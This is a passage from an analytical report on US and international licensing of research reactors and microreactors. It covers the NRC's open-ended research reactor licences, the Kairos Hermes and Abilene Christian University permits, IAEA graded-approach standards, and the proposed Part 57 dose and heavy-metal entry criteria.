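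The reports differ mainly in how much the owner has to prove on each subject. For a large water-cooled plant, the owner has traditionally assumed a lasting loss of coolant that badly damages the core, then relied on a nearly leak-tight building to contain the release. The owner must therefore provide detailed evidence about emergency pumps, backup power and the building. A research reactor owner can instead assume a maximum hypothetical accident and often needs much less equipment to survive it. Of the 26 American research reactors whose cores sit in pools or tanks of water, 24 need no emergency core cooling system. The other two need one only to direct water over the core after shutdown until air can cool it. The NRC's review plan for large plants also has chapters on probabilistic risk assessment and on the design of control rooms for human operators, which NUREG-1537 lacks.

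Simpler applications also suit the applicants' small staffs. The NRC found that some low-power reactors have one part-time employee, and that even the larger ones have only four or five full-time staff, who handle licensing on top of their other work.

### Licences without an end date

The renewal rule was a response to a backlog of renewal applications. Most research reactors got their first licences in the late 1950s and 1960s, for terms of 10 to 40 years. Renewal was largely paperwork until 1976, when the NRC decided to review each reactor as thoroughly as a new one. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 diverted its staff from this work for several years. The agency later renewed many licences in a short period, so they began to expire close together in the late 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, security work and the conversion of reactors to low-enriched fuel delayed the reviews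 again. Reactors ran for years on expired licences, which the rules allowed as long as the owner had applied in time.

In 2008 the Commission told its staff to streamline the process. The following year the staff introduced interim guidance that gave reactors below 2 MW a limited review of the most important matters, mainly the reactor's design and operation, the accident analysis and the technical specifications. The permanent rule followed 15 years later.

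The rule abolishes licence terms for research reactors that have passed a review under NUREG-1537. Their owners must send the NRC an updated safety analysis report at least every five years. Testing facilities and commercial non-power reactors keep fixed terms. To keep one running while its renewal is reviewed, the owner must now apply at least two years before the licence expires, rather than 30 days.

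The NRC gave three reasons. Research reactors hold little radioactive material and run at low temperature and pressure. Ageing has caused few problems, since worn instruments tend to shut the reactor down and monitors quickly detect leaking fuel. The designs also hardly change, and all owners combined request about five licence amendments a year.

The NRC expects the average facility to save between $78,000 and $166,000 over 20 years, or at most about $8,000 a year. The agency expects to save $12 million itself over the same period.

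The rule also shifts the burden of action from the owner to the NRC. Under a fixed term, the owner had to justify renewing the licence every 20 years or so, and the public could contest the renewal. Now the NRC has to notice a problem and decide to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Members of the public can read the updated reports and petition the agency, but the agency no longer has to make a decision on a set date. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a pool reactor with decades of good records, but the rule applies equally to new research reactors of unfamiliar design, which have no comparable record of how they age.

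### Hermes, a 35 MW testing facility

Kairos Power, a California company, is developing reactors that are cooled by molten fluoride salt and use TRISO fuel in graphite pebbles. Its Hermes reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would produce 35 MW of heat. Under the old definition, that output made it a testing facility.

Before applying, Kairos sent the NRC reports on 11 subjects, including the coolant, the fuel and the graphite. It filed the main part of its application in September 2021. NRC staff completed the safety evaluation in June 2023, about 18 months after accepting the application, and the environmental impact statement two months later. The advisory committee's subcommittee met five times about Hermes before the full committee recommended a permit. Nobody asked to contest the application, but the Commission still held its mandatory hearing in October. It authorised the permit on 12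 December 2023, just over 26 months after Kairos filed the main part of the application, according to the NRC's *NRC to Issue Construction Permit for Kairos Hermes Test Reactor in Tennessee* (2023).

The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2023) recommended two conditions for Kairos's construction permit. Kairos had to map the rock in its excavations, to confirm that no dissolved limestone lay beneath the safety-related structures, and apply its quality assurance programme to design, purchasing and construction. The permit did not approve any design feature as safe. Kairos still had nine research tasks to finish, including tests of the fuel pebbles and development of a device that directs the flow of salt when the pumps stop. Staff judged that these tasks could wait until the operating licence application.

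NUREG-1537 did not cover every aspect of such an unusual reactor, so staff also used the NRC's guidance on design criteria for reactors without water cooling and an engineering code for high-temperature metal parts. For the environmental review, they used a chapter written mainly for isotope plants. Although the hazard was small, the "lighter" regime still involved a substantial technical review because the technology was new.

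### Abilene Christian University's 1 MW reactor

Abilene Christian University in Texas plans to put a molten salt reactor, with fuel dissolved in the salt, in an existing science building on its campus. The NRC's *Abilene Christian University; Molten Salt Research Reactor; Environmental Assessment* describes a reactor of "up to 1 megawatt-thermal". Under the old definition, a liquid-fuelled reactor became a testing facility only above 1 MW, so Abilene's counted as a research reactor because its maximum power was exactly at the limit. At 1.1 MW, it would have needed review by the advisory committee, a mandatory hearing and a full environmental impact statement instead of a shorter environmental assessment.

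The lighter procedure saved little time. The university applied in August 2022 and got its permit in September 2024, about 25 months later, according to the NRC's *Construction Permit Application Documents for the MSRR*. The safety review took 22 months from acceptance, longer than the review for Hermes, a reactor with 35 times the power. NRC staff sent 25 sets of audit questions. The university revised its safety report twice and asked three times for more time to answer formal requests.

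The comparison is imperfect because Kairos had settled many technical questions before it applied, and its 26 months do not include that work. Still, the Abilene record suggests that the applicant's preparation and the novelty of the design affect the length of a review at least as much as the legal class does.

The university must still apply for an operating licence, according to *NRC Issues Construction Permit for Abilene Christian University Research Reactor in Texas* (2024). If it succeeds, and the reactor is still not classed as a testing facility, the licence will have no end date. The last six sets of audit questions all concerned how the reactor's materials would degrade. The NRC's argument for open-ended licences relies on experience with older reactors to address degradation.

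### When a demonstration counts as research

Both projects serve a commercial plan. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Approves Construction Permit for Hermes Demonstration Reactor* (2023), Kairos Power calls Hermes a critical step towards commercialising its technology. The Abilene reactor will be the first Natura MSR-1, a design from the company Natura Resources, according to Abilene Christian University (2024). These commercial aims raise the question of whether such reactors should benefit from a rule that Congress wrote to encourage research.

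The regulations favour the developers, because the NRC's definition of research and development includes putting scientific findings into practice "for experimental and demonstration purposes". The reactors will produce data that no calculation could supply, and the dose to neighbours in an accident does not depend on the owner's commercial plans. It is also safer to discover a design fault in a small demonstration reactor than in a full-sized power station.

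One argument against licensing developers' demonstration reactors under section 104(c) is that the section offers light regulation in return for research, and a developer may keep much of what it learns to itself. A company with investors and waiting customers may also be under more pressure than a university to keep to a schedule. A third objection is that regulators know least about the first reactor of its kind. This supports a thorough technical review whatever the owner's motive, and Hermes had one. It is harder to decide whether section 104(c) should cover a series of demonstrations that gradually turns into a business.

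Hermes 2 comes closer to that. It would have two more 35 MW reactors on the same principle, and the American Public Power Association reported that they would share a power system. The NRC nonetheless described it as a "non-power test reactor facility" in *NRC To Issue Construction Permits for Kairos Hermes 2 Test Facility*, and authorised the permits in less than 18 months, after a written hearing.

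Congress addressed part of the problem in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, which it passed in part to encourage private investment in research and test reactors. Until then, section 104(c) excluded any facility of the type covered by section 104(b), the provision for industrial and commercial facilities. The 2019 Act replaced this exclusion with a financial test. The owner of a research reactor may sell energy and services, but these sales may recover no more than 75 per cent of the annual cost of owning and operating the reactor, and energy sales alone no more than 50 per cent. Income from research, education and training does not count toward these limits.

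Suppose a reactor costs $20 million a year to own and run. Its owner could sell up to $15 million a year of energy and services such as isotope production, including up to $10 million of energy. The remaining $5 million would have to come from research contracts, teaching, grants or the owner's own funds. The U.S. Code could also be read as limiting energy to half of the permitted sales, or $7.5 million.

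The test shows fairly clearly whether a reactor is mainly a business, but it measures income rather than purpose or risk. A prototype that sells nothing passes easily, even if it was built only to win orders for the next model. Because the limits are shares of cost, an expensive reactor may sell more energy than a cheap one and still count as research.

Commercial microreactors cannot use this route because their owners would build them to sell energy at a profit, which puts them under section 103. The NRC considered licensing them under its non-power rules but decided against it, because it had revised those rules mainly to simplify renewals, not to license reactors in large numbers. Its proposed Part 57 borrows from the research reactor approach, but the instruction in section 104(c) does not cover commercial microreactors, so the agency has to justify the lighter requirements by the reactors'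 low hazard.

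## Grading requirement by requirement under international standards

American law divides research reactors by a single threshold, formerly a power level in megawatts and now an accident dose of 1 rem. Under IAEA standards, by contrast, every research reactor starts with the same full set of requirements, and the operator and regulator then decide how much work each requirement calls for at that reactor.

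*Safety of Research Reactors* (SSR-3), published by the IAEA in 2016, sets out 90 requirements covering a reactor's life from the choice of site to plans for dismantling. The agency's 2023 guide on the graded approach, SSG-22 (Rev. 1), goes through them in turn and explains which ones an operator can scale down. IAEA standards bind the agency and any country it assists with a reactor. Most other countries have adopted them voluntarily.

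Operators may not use grading to avoid meeting a requirement. Under SSR-3, they must identify each requirement they apply in a lighter form and justify the decision with safety analysis or engineering judgement.

### The two steps

The first step is to put the reactor in one of three categories, according to how far radiological harm could reach:

- **High hazard:** a significant hazard beyond the site. Typical reasons are high power, a large radioactive inventory or high-pressure experimental equipment.
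- **Medium hazard:** a hazard on the site only. Reactors of up to a few megawatts with a limited inventory usually belong here.
- **Low hazard:** no hazard beyond the reactor hall and the experimental areas connected to it. These reactors have low power and a small inventory, and may need no cooling system.

The IAEA lists eleven factors to weigh in this decision:

- the reactor's power
- the potential source term
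- the amount and enrichment of the nuclear material
- spent fuel, high-pressure systems, heating systems and flammable materials
- the type of fuel element
- the type and mass of the coolant, the moderator (which slows neutrons) and the reflector (which returns them to the core)
- how much reactivity someone could add, how fast, and what would counteract it
- the quality of the containment
- the experiments
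- the site, including natural hazards and nearness to people
- how easily staff can rearrange the reactor

In the second step, the operator takes each requirement in turn and works out what would happen if the equipment or management process it covers failed. Those consequences and the reactor's category determine how rigorous the analysis must be, how often staff test the equipment, who approves the work and how closely it is supervised.

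The IAEA gives the example of regenerating the resin that purifies a reactor's water. If the purified water goes to a storage tank, a mistake does little harm and a simple written procedure is enough. If the resin cleans the water that cools the core, a mistake could wash resin into the core, so the procedure needs more detail and a stricter review, although the technology is the same. Even the resin used for the storage tank's water can need more care, because drying it may release radioactive material into the air.

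Operators have to repeat this exercise whenever they change the reactor, which can happen often at a research reactor. The guide sorts modifications and new experiments by their effect on safety. If the effect is major, the operator updates the safety analysis and may need the regulator's authorisation. If it is significant, the existing analysis still holds but the operating limits change, and the regulator must approve the new limits. Changes with little or no effect need less review.

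### Safety analysis at 100 watts, 1 MW and 20 MW

For the safety analysis requirement, the IAEA gives examples of grading by hazard category rather than by power, but a 100-watt critical assembly would normally be in the low category, a 1 MW pool reactor in the medium category and a 20 MW reactor in the high category.

Some of the work is the same for all three. Each operator must identify every foreseeable event that could have serious consequences or is reasonably likely, compare the calculated doses with the regulator's criteria, and use the results to set operating limits.

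The amount of work starts to differ with external hazards such as earthquakes. The operator first assumes that an earthquake releases the reactor's entire radioactive inventory. If that release would cause no unacceptable harm, the operator can skip further study of earthquakes. The critical assembly would probably pass, because a person outside would receive only about 0.03 rem at the 280 rem per megawatt calculated earlier for iodine-131. The 1 MW and 20 MW reactors would fail by a wide margin, so their operators would have to study the earthquake hazard at their sites. The IAEA recommends the same test for volcanoes and a similar one for floods.

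The operator of the critical assembly can often cover all accidents inside the plant with one very pessimistic calculation. An assembly without pumps cannot have a pump failure, and one whose fuel can safely sit in air needs no safety equipment for a loss of water. An accidental chain reaction may be the only event the operator has to examine beyond those the design must withstand.

The operator of a 1 MW reactor can combine several events into one that is worse than any of them and show that the reactor still meets the criteria. This avoids much of the work of analyzing each event separately.

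A 20 MW reactor may not meet the criteria in a combined event of this kind. The operator then has to analyse many events individually, with less pessimistic assumptions and better evidence, and may also estimate their probabilities. The analysis also tends to show that more equipment is needed. A low-power reactor might need to shut down automatically on only one cooling signal, the temperature of the water leaving the core, while a high-power reactor might need signals for the temperature on both sides of the core, the flow, the pressure drop across the core and the pressure at the pumps.

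| | Critical assembly, 100 W | Pool reactor, 1 MW | Research reactor, 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely hazard category | low | medium | high |
| Dose if all iodine-131 escaped | 0.03 rem | 280 rem | 5,600 rem |
| Accident analysis | one bounding calculation may be enough | several events combined into one | many events analysed separately |
| Cooling | often no system needed | natural circulation or pumps | pumps, possibly with emergency power |
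| Building | no special containment | controlled ventilation | possibly a pressure-retaining containment |

Operators of low-hazard reactors accept wider safety margins in exchange for simpler analysis. They can set cautious design limits because their reactors never come near those limits. A 20 MW reactor with equally cautious limits might be unable to do its job, so its operator has to justify narrower margins. NRC applicants face a similar choice between analyzing a hypothetical accident and a credible one.

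A reactor in a low category can still be more hazardous in some ways than one in a higher category. The IAEA warns that a critical assembly can expose its staff to more external radiation than a more powerful reactor. Some assemblies are also in ordinary industrial buildings, where an accident could contaminate the surroundings more than an accident at a larger reactor inside a containment. An operator who relied only on the first step could miss both problems.

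### What grading can and cannot reduce

In general, the safety function is fixed, but the means of achieving it can vary. Every reactor must be able to shut down even if any single component of the shutdown system fails, but a low-hazard reactor may need fewer backup channels. A high-hazard reactor might run the cables of its two shutdown systems on separate floors, while a lower-hazard one could run them through the same room.

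| Required at every research reactor | What may be scaled down |
|---|---|
| Reliable shutdown | number of backup channels, extent of instruments |
| A full list of events that could start an accident | depth of analysis of each event |
| Limits that protect the barriers around the fuel | depth of analysis behind the limits |
| A safety committee independent of the reactor manager | its size and how often it meets |
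| A stop for checks before the first fuel goes in | number of other stops during start-up |
| Maintenance, testing and inspection | frequency, procedures and number of staff |

A few duties hardly vary. The operator always has the prime responsibility for safety and must build a strong safety culture. It must also keep unauthorised people away from the reactor, control planned radioactive discharges and keep track of every fuel element.

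An operator can still leave out equipment it does not need. A critical assembly that gives off almost no heat can meet the cooling requirement without a cooling system if the safety analysis shows that none is needed. The result is much like a waiver, except that the requirement still applies. If the operator later wants to raise the power, it has to show again that the core will stay cool.

The IAEA does not always cleanly separate requirements that can be graded from those that cannot. For example, it advises that operators cannot grade the duty to design for every challenge a reactor may face, but adds that low-hazard reactors typically need less analysis to show that their equipment can meet those challenges.

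National regulators can turn such case-by-case decisions into fixed lists. The IAEA's *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021) includes an example from Pakistan. Before loading fuel, the owner of a power reactor there must submit 13 kinds of document. The owner of a research reactor must submit all of these except the probabilistic safety analysis, which is waived because the design is simpler and the radiological risk lower. Later safety reviews cover every standard topic for a power reactor but only selected topics for a research reactor. The lists make the paperwork predictable, but almost all of the grading is still in how detailed each document must be.

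### Canadian grading and British proportionality

Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, also takes a graded approach to choosing which type of rule to use. A regulation binds everyone it covers, but it needs government approval and takes 18 months to four years to make. A regulatory document takes up to three years and binds a company only if the company's licence refers to it. A licence condition binds one licensee. According to the IAEA, the Commission starts with the simplest and most specific option and moves to a broader one only if the first would not solve the problem. It can deal with an unusual reactor through that reactor's licence, without changing the rules for other reactors.

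British regulators usually speak of proportionality. British law requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Every nuclear site licence carries the same standard conditions, including the one Imperial College London held for its 100 kW teaching reactor near Ascot, which closed in 2012. Many conditions require the licensee to make "adequate arrangements" for tasks such as training or maintenance. What counts as adequate depends on the hazard, so a university and a power company can satisfy the same condition with very different amounts of work.

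Canada and Britain treat small power reactors as power reactors, not as large research reactors. In April 2025 the Canadian regulator used its rules for power reactors to license Ontario Power Generation to build a reactor of about 300 MW electrical at Darlington. In 2022 British regulators began assessing Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor through the process they had used for large designs.

This matches the IAEA's standards, since SSR-3 excludes reactors that produce electricity or district heating. It also matches the SMR Regulators' Forum's *Report from Working Group on Graded Approach* (2018), by regulators and technical experts from Canada, France, Russia and the United States. The Forum's members agreed that small modular reactors should start from the requirements for nuclear power plants. An applicant may then argue for a lighter way of meeting them.

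The strength of that argument depends largely on evidence. Developers say that their reactors deserve lighter treatment because they have fewer systems and rely on natural effects such as gravity and convection. But regulators give credit for such features only once tests or operating experience have confirmed them, and a new design has little of either. The Forum notes that earlier demonstration plants needed wider safety margins, additional equipment or operating restrictions. A first microreactor would have a small inventory, which is a reason to require less, but also an unproven design, which is a reason to require more.

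The Forum found no consensus on how to apply grading in specific cases, and companies were still asking how much proof regulators would want. The NRC took part in the Forum's work and, eight years later, chose fixed entry criteria for microreactors in its proposed Part 57.

### The cost of relying on judgement

The IAEA's method can account for hazards that a single threshold misses, such as a pressurised experiment or a core that staff rearrange every week. It also avoids a sudden jump in duties at a threshold, but two regulators can reach different conclusions about similar reactors.

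The IAEA sends teams of experts to review national regulators, and these teams have found that countries understand and apply grading differently. Most of the reviews led to recommendations or suggestions about grading, and regulators told the agency that they had difficulty applying it systematically. One aim of the 2023 revision was to bring together guidance on grading that had been spread across the agency's other research reactor guides.

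Treating similar reactors differently is sometimes justified. In a country with a small nuclear programme, an operator may need its own specialists and a large stock of spare parts. The IAEA points out that the operator of a similar reactor elsewhere could get both from outside. But other differences may only reflect who reviewed the application. The Forum notes that IAEA standards require regulators to be consistent and to prevent individual staff from making subjective decisions. These requirements are hard to reconcile with a method that leaves the final decision to experts.

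The usual remedy is to set the criteria in advance and record the reasons for each decision. Canada's regulator did this in a worked example that ranked three proposed regulatory documents, on the graded approach, fire protection and chemistry control. Staff gave each document 9, 5 or 1 on several questions and averaged the scores. For urgency, the averages were 7.67, 6.33 and 5 respectively. For importance, the published table shows 7.67 for all three, although the scores listed for fire protection (5, 9 and 5) average 6.33. Staff also scored the fire protection document as addressing little or no risk to health and safety, and the chemistry control document as addressing a moderate risk. Other experts could easily have disagreed. The scores still depend on judgement, but because they are published, an outsider can find the error in the table and question the scores.

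Case-by-case grading also requires the operator to justify each reduction. This can be a burden for a small university staff, and a fixed exemption would be simpler.

Grading requirement by requirement suits research reactors because they are few and varied, and a national regulator can get to know each one. It would suit factory-built microreactors less well. A company that plans to sell a hundred identical units needs to know the requirements before it finalizes the design, and its customers in different countries would want each regulator to set the same requirements.

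## How the proposed US microreactor rule decides which reactors qualify

The NRC wrote Part 57 for companies that plan to build many copies of one design. In its cost estimate, the agency assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, more than one a week. Some of the reactors would be fueled at the factory and shipped in a few containers to power remote towns, military bases or disaster relief. A reactor that meets the entry criteria would not have to meet several requirements for large plants, including an emergency planning zone and full-time resident inspectors.

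### Why the NRC wrote another set of rules

NRC staff began work on microreactor policy in 2020, according to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*. Congress told the agency in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to develop a risk-based way of licensing microreactors and add it to its rules by July 2027. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump asked for "high-volume licensing" of microreactors and modular reactors, and set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule.

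The order also told the NRC to consider general licences, which a regulation grants to everyone who meets its conditions, without an individual application. The NRC concluded that the Atomic Energy Act allows general licences only for important parts of a reactor, and that a whole reactor still needs its own licence. Part 57 would therefore use a general licence to let companies begin some construction early, but only for designs that the NRC has approved and that someone has already built and started up. Some reactor operators would also work under a general licence.

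Developers could already choose among three sets of rules, known by their part numbers in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under Part 50, a company gets a permit to build and later a licence to operate. Part 52 combines the two steps. Both are largely tailored to large water-cooled reactors, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

The NRC considered amending these rules for microreactors and decided against it. Under a Part 52 licence, the finished plant has to pass a list of inspections, tests and analyses. The NRC designed this system for water-cooled reactors, and a hearing on whether a plant has passed could delay its start. Part 50's requirements for commercial reactors were also designed for water-cooled reactors, so microreactor companies using it would keep asking for exemptions from rules that don't fit their designs. The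 NRC expects Part 57 to save the industry and itself $3.76 billion, mostly or entirely by avoiding such requests. That figure discounts future savings by 7 per cent a year, and at 3 per cent it rises to $11.84 billion. Both figures depend on a guess at the number of applicants, since the market barely exists.

### Part 53 and its abandoned lighter track

Part 53 is the newest of the three. The NRC completed it in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline Congress set in 2019, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). It is optional, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* lists water-cooled reactors, small modular reactors and microreactors among those that can use it.

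The NRC thought microreactors needed a different rule because Part 53 has to work for large, complex reactors as well as small ones, and relies on a risk analysis that can handle both. For a large plant, this means a probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers trace the chains of failures that could lead to a radioactive release and estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. This takes specialists, time and data on how often components fail, and a company with a new, simple reactor may have little of any of these.

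An early draft of Part 53 offered such companies a lighter track called the Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights. An applicant whose worst assumed accident gave a low enough dose could have used that result instead of a full probabilistic assessment. The NRC's advisory committee criticised the track in 2022, and the agency dropped it before completing the rule.

The difficulty with any exemption of this kind is that an applicant can be confident of having found the worst accident only after a thorough search for what could go wrong, and that search is a large part of a risk assessment. But without a less demanding option, the applicant for a small reactor may have to produce an analysis out of proportion to the reactor's hazard. In its *Public Comment on Part 57 Rulemaking* (2026), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes new nuclear energy, asks the NRC to consider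 adding a graded risk assessment for low-consequence reactors to Part 53.

Part 57 applies the idea behind the abandoned track more widely. A low dose in one assumed accident would help a reactor qualify for a set of lighter rules, and applicants could choose their own method of risk analysis. The NRC argues that the safety of simple designs can be understood from their basic physical features without sophisticated probabilistic methods.

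### The dose limit and the fuel limit

Section 57.25 of the proposal contains two entry criteria, and a reactor has to meet both.

Under the dose criterion, nobody in the unrestricted area, the land where the owner does not control access, may receive more than 1 rem over the whole duration of an assumed accident. The applicant assumes an accident that "bounds a broad range of design basis accidents", meaning it is at least as severe as the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. Applicants can use either a maximum hypothetical or a maximum credible accident, and must in either case also assume that one piece of safety-related equipment fails.

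The fuel criterion limits each reactor to 10 tonnes of thorium, uranium and plutonium, which engineers call heavy metal. Only the mass of the metal counts toward the limit, not the oxygen in oxide fuel, the graphite around TRISO grains or the salt in a molten salt reactor.

A developer whose reactor fails either test can still apply under Part 50, 52 or 53, but those rules were written for much larger plants. A reactor with 9.9 tonnes could use Part 57, while a nearly identical one with 10.1 tonnes could not.

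### Why the NRC rejected a power limit

The proposal is known as the microreactor rule, but it sets no limit on reactor power. Its full title also includes "other reactors with comparable risk profiles". The NRC argues that designs differ too much for power to be a fair test, and that a reactor with strong natural safety features may reasonably be allowed more power than one without them. It used similar reasoning in 2024, when it dropped the 10 MW dividing line between research reactors and testing facilities.

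The NRC made the dose calculation the main test because it accounts for how much of a reactor's inventory of short-lived fission products could escape, which a power limit would not. A power limit would still have some advantages, because every application already states the maximum power, and both decay heat and that inventory are proportional to it.

By itself, the dose test could admit a large plant whose owner bought enough land, as the NRC acknowledges. Suppose that a 10 MW reactor just meets the limit at 100 metres. If a 3,000 MW reactor released the same share of its inventory, the release would be 300 times as large. Because the plume's concentration falls roughly with the square of the distance, the larger reactor would meet the same limit at about 1.7 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 9 square kilometres, and a power company could buy that much land in a thinly populated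 area.

The large plant would then fall under rules that leave out many traditional protections. Under the older rules, water-cooled plants must have emergency cooling that can handle a large break in the cooling system. Power reactors must also have plans and equipment for events worse than those in their design analysis, and Part 52 requires design features for severe accidents.

The mass limit is meant to make up for their absence by restricting the decay heat and the possible release in an accident that the analysis did not cover. An applicant cannot meet the limit by buying land or by arguing that a failure is unlikely.

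### How the NRC arrived at 10 tonnes

To choose a figure, the NRC compared the fuel in a range of reactors, using published descriptions and a set of computer codes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The comparison included large water-cooled reactors of about 2,600 to 4,400 MW, three small water-cooled designs, and reactors of about 5 to 2,250 MW cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt.

| Reactors in the comparison | Heavy metal at the start of a fuel cycle |
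|---|---|
| Large water-cooled reactors | about 71 to 154 tonnes |
| One large molten salt reactor | about 43 tonnes |
| Every other design | 9.3 tonnes or less |

The masses of heavy metal fall only slightly as the fuel burns and fission turns some of the metal into lighter elements. At the end of a cycle, the large water-cooled reactors hold 69 to 148 tonnes and the small group holds at most 8.7 tonnes.

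The NRC then reviewed scientific studies, safety evaluations and environmental reviews to see how different reactor types behave in accidents. Large water-cooled reactors run at high pressure and depend on several active safety systems. Many other designs run at low pressure, slow their own chain reaction as they heat up, and can shed decay heat for a long time without pumps or operators. The NRC concluded that designs within the 10-tonne limit were likely to have these favourable features. In their briefing to the advisory committee, Dickson and colleagues also cited experience from earlier reactor reviews.

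The comparison shows that a 10-tonne limit separates two groups of reactors, but not that hazard changes at that point. No design in the sample lies between 9.3 and about 43 tonnes, so a limit of 15, 20 or 40 tonnes would have sorted the sample the same way. The NRC picked a round number near the bottom of the gap, a cautious choice that is defensible for a first rule of its kind.

The NRC also links mass to design features and those features to safety, but it does not link mass directly to dose. Low mass and passive cooling occurred together in the reactors it examined, but low mass does not make a reactor passively safe. A designer could meet the mass limit with a compact, high-power core that overheats quickly when its pumps stop. Part 57 would have to exclude that reactor by other means.

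### What mass leaves out

Ten tonnes of heavy metal can produce very different amounts of power, depending on how enriched the fuel is, how the core is built and how quickly the operator uses up the fuel. The table below applies the iodine-131 and decay heat figures used earlier to three imaginary reactors, each with 10 tonnes.

| Thermal power from 10 tonnes | Iodine-131 in the core | Heat one hour after a long run | Share of the iodine that may escape for 1 rem |
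|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ Bq | 200 kW | 1 in 5,600 |
| 300 MW | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ Bq | 3 MW | 1 in 84,000 |
| 1,500 MW | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ Bq | 15 MW | 1 in 420,000 |

All three reactors meet the fuel criterion, although the largest gives off 75 times as much decay heat as the smallest. The mass limit would therefore give people living near the three reactors very different levels of protection in an accident that the analysis did not cover.

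Mass is a better guide to long-lived fission products. Each tonne of fuel can release only a limited amount of energy, its maximum burnup, before it has to be replaced, so the mass of fuel in a core limits the total energy the core can produce. The amount of caesium-137 depends mainly on that total. A limit on mass therefore sets a rough upper limit on caesium-137, which does most to contaminate land for decades, though that upper limit is higher for fuels that can reach a high burnup.

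Jack Devanney, an engineer behind the ThorCon molten salt reactor design, makes the bluntest case against the fuel criterion in *Part 57*, calling heavy metal "a very, very strange metric". Devanney argues that regulators who want one number for the worst a reactor could do should use the largest inventory of fission products it will ever hold. Devanney also expects that good designers trying to get the most power from 10 tonnes of heavy metal could exceed 500 MW of electricity by going through the fuel more quickly. At the usual efficiency of about a third, that requires 1,500 MW of heat, the output of the reactor in the table.

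The 500 MW figure is an engineer's guess, not based on a specific design, but the physics supports the general point. The suggested replacement would also be practical, because Part 57 would already require each application to state the reactor's inventory of radioactive material. The NRC would still have to decide how to add up substances that do different amounts of harm. It could weight each one by its dose coefficient, as the dose calculation does. A limit on inventory would track the worst possible release much more closely than a limit on mass, and it wouldn't depend on the applicant's claims about barriers and filters.

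### Which small modular reactors would pass

The NRC's sample included three small water-cooled designs. Devanney finds from the agency's table of masses that the uprated version of a small pressurised water reactor from NuScale, an American company, only just qualifies. That reactor would produce about 77 MW of electricity, so the microreactor rule would admit a unit several times more powerful than most microreactors.

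Larger water-cooled designs would probably exceed the limit of 10 tonnes of heavy metal. The large reactors in the sample produce roughly 30 to 40 MW of heat per tonne. At 30 MW per tonne, 10 tonnes gives 300 MW of heat, or about 100 MW of electricity. A reactor at the top of the small modular class, with 900 MW of heat, would need about 25 to 30 tonnes. By this rough measure, the unit that Ontario Power Generation is building at Darlington, which is designed to produce 300 MW of electricity, and Rolls-Royce's larger design would both be well over the limit.

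These reactors would fall in or near the gap in the NRC's sample, so the gap partly reflects which designs the agency chose to study. They may well not belong under lighter rules, but the NRC would need to argue that from how they behave in accidents, because its comparison of masses does not settle the question.

Designs with more highly enriched fuel get more power from each tonne and have more room under the limit. Devanney, who has an interest in the result, roughly estimates that a somewhat derated ThorCon module could qualify. The module normally produces 557 MW of heat and 258 MW of electricity, more than three times the output of a NuScale module.

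Devanney considers and rejects the idea that the NRC chose the limit to help NuScale. Devanney guesses instead that officials know how elastic the metric is and will apply Part 57 to larger reactors once a small one has proved the rule works, but offers no evidence of such a plan. A simpler explanation is that the NRC wanted to include all the small designs in its sample and rounded up to 10 tonnes.

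A fixed limit gives designers a reason to aim just below it. Abilene Christian University's reactor had a maximum power of exactly 1 MW, the point at which the old rules would have become stricter. Under Part 57, a company whose design slightly exceeded the 10-tonne limit could raise the enrichment, refuel more often or split one large core into two smaller ones. Some of these changes would make the reactor safer, while others would only change its classification. The limit covers only what is in the reactor, not fuel stored elsewhere on the site.

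### The six design attributes

A reactor that meets both limits must also have six "design criteria attributes". The NRC lists them separately from the entry criteria, but a design that lacks any of them must use different rules.

| Attribute | What the design must provide |
|---|---|
| Reactivity control | control of power in normal operation, rapid shutdown in an accident, and net feedback that reduces reactivity as power rises |
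| Heat removal | highly reliable passive removal of decay heat |
| Fission product retention | protection for the barriers that keep radioactive material inside |
| Shielding | protection from direct radiation in operation, shutdown and transport, with shields that survive accidents |
| Effluent control | compliance with the ordinary limits on routine releases |
| Security by design | security problems solved through the design where possible |

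The first three correspond to the basic tasks of any reactor. The proposed rule differs from the older rules mainly in how a reactor must do them. Passive heat removal relies on natural processes such as convection and radiation, so it continues when the power fails. This requirement should exclude the compact, pump-dependent core that could meet the mass limit.

The feedback requirement applies to the net effect. In some sodium-cooled reactors, for example, boiling coolant can add reactivity, so the designer has to show that other effects, such as the expansion of hot fuel, more than cancel this out. But the requirement does not limit excess reactivity, so a core could meet it and still hold enough excess reactivity for a serious power surge if a control rod were removed very quickly. The applicant would have to address that in the accident analysis.

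The other three attributes are less useful for deciding which reactors qualify. Every licensed reactor must meet the NRC's ordinary radiation limits, which cover shielding and effluents, and the words "where possible" leave the security attribute open to interpretation. The third attribute is more specific. Reactors that leave the factory with fuel inside must have built-in features to prevent an accidental chain reaction during transport.

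An applicant can support its claims with analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or a combination of these. The proposed Part 57 has firm numbers for dose and mass but none for "highly reliable", the requirement that bears most on how a reactor behaves in an accident. NRC staff would therefore have to judge how much proof is enough for a cooling system that nobody has yet used commercially. This resembles the case-by-case judgement in the IAEA's approach.

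### Whether the mass limit is needed

At public meetings in July 2025, several participants asked the NRC to drop the mass limit and rely on the 1 rem criterion alone. The NRC kept the limit in the proposal but asked the public whether a performance-based test should replace it.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance would also remove the mass limit but keep the six attributes and the dose test. It argues that the attributes are already binding and select for passive safety, so the mass limit would only risk excluding a safe design with heavy fuel. A large molten salt reactor with low pressure, strong negative feedback and passive cooling might be one example.

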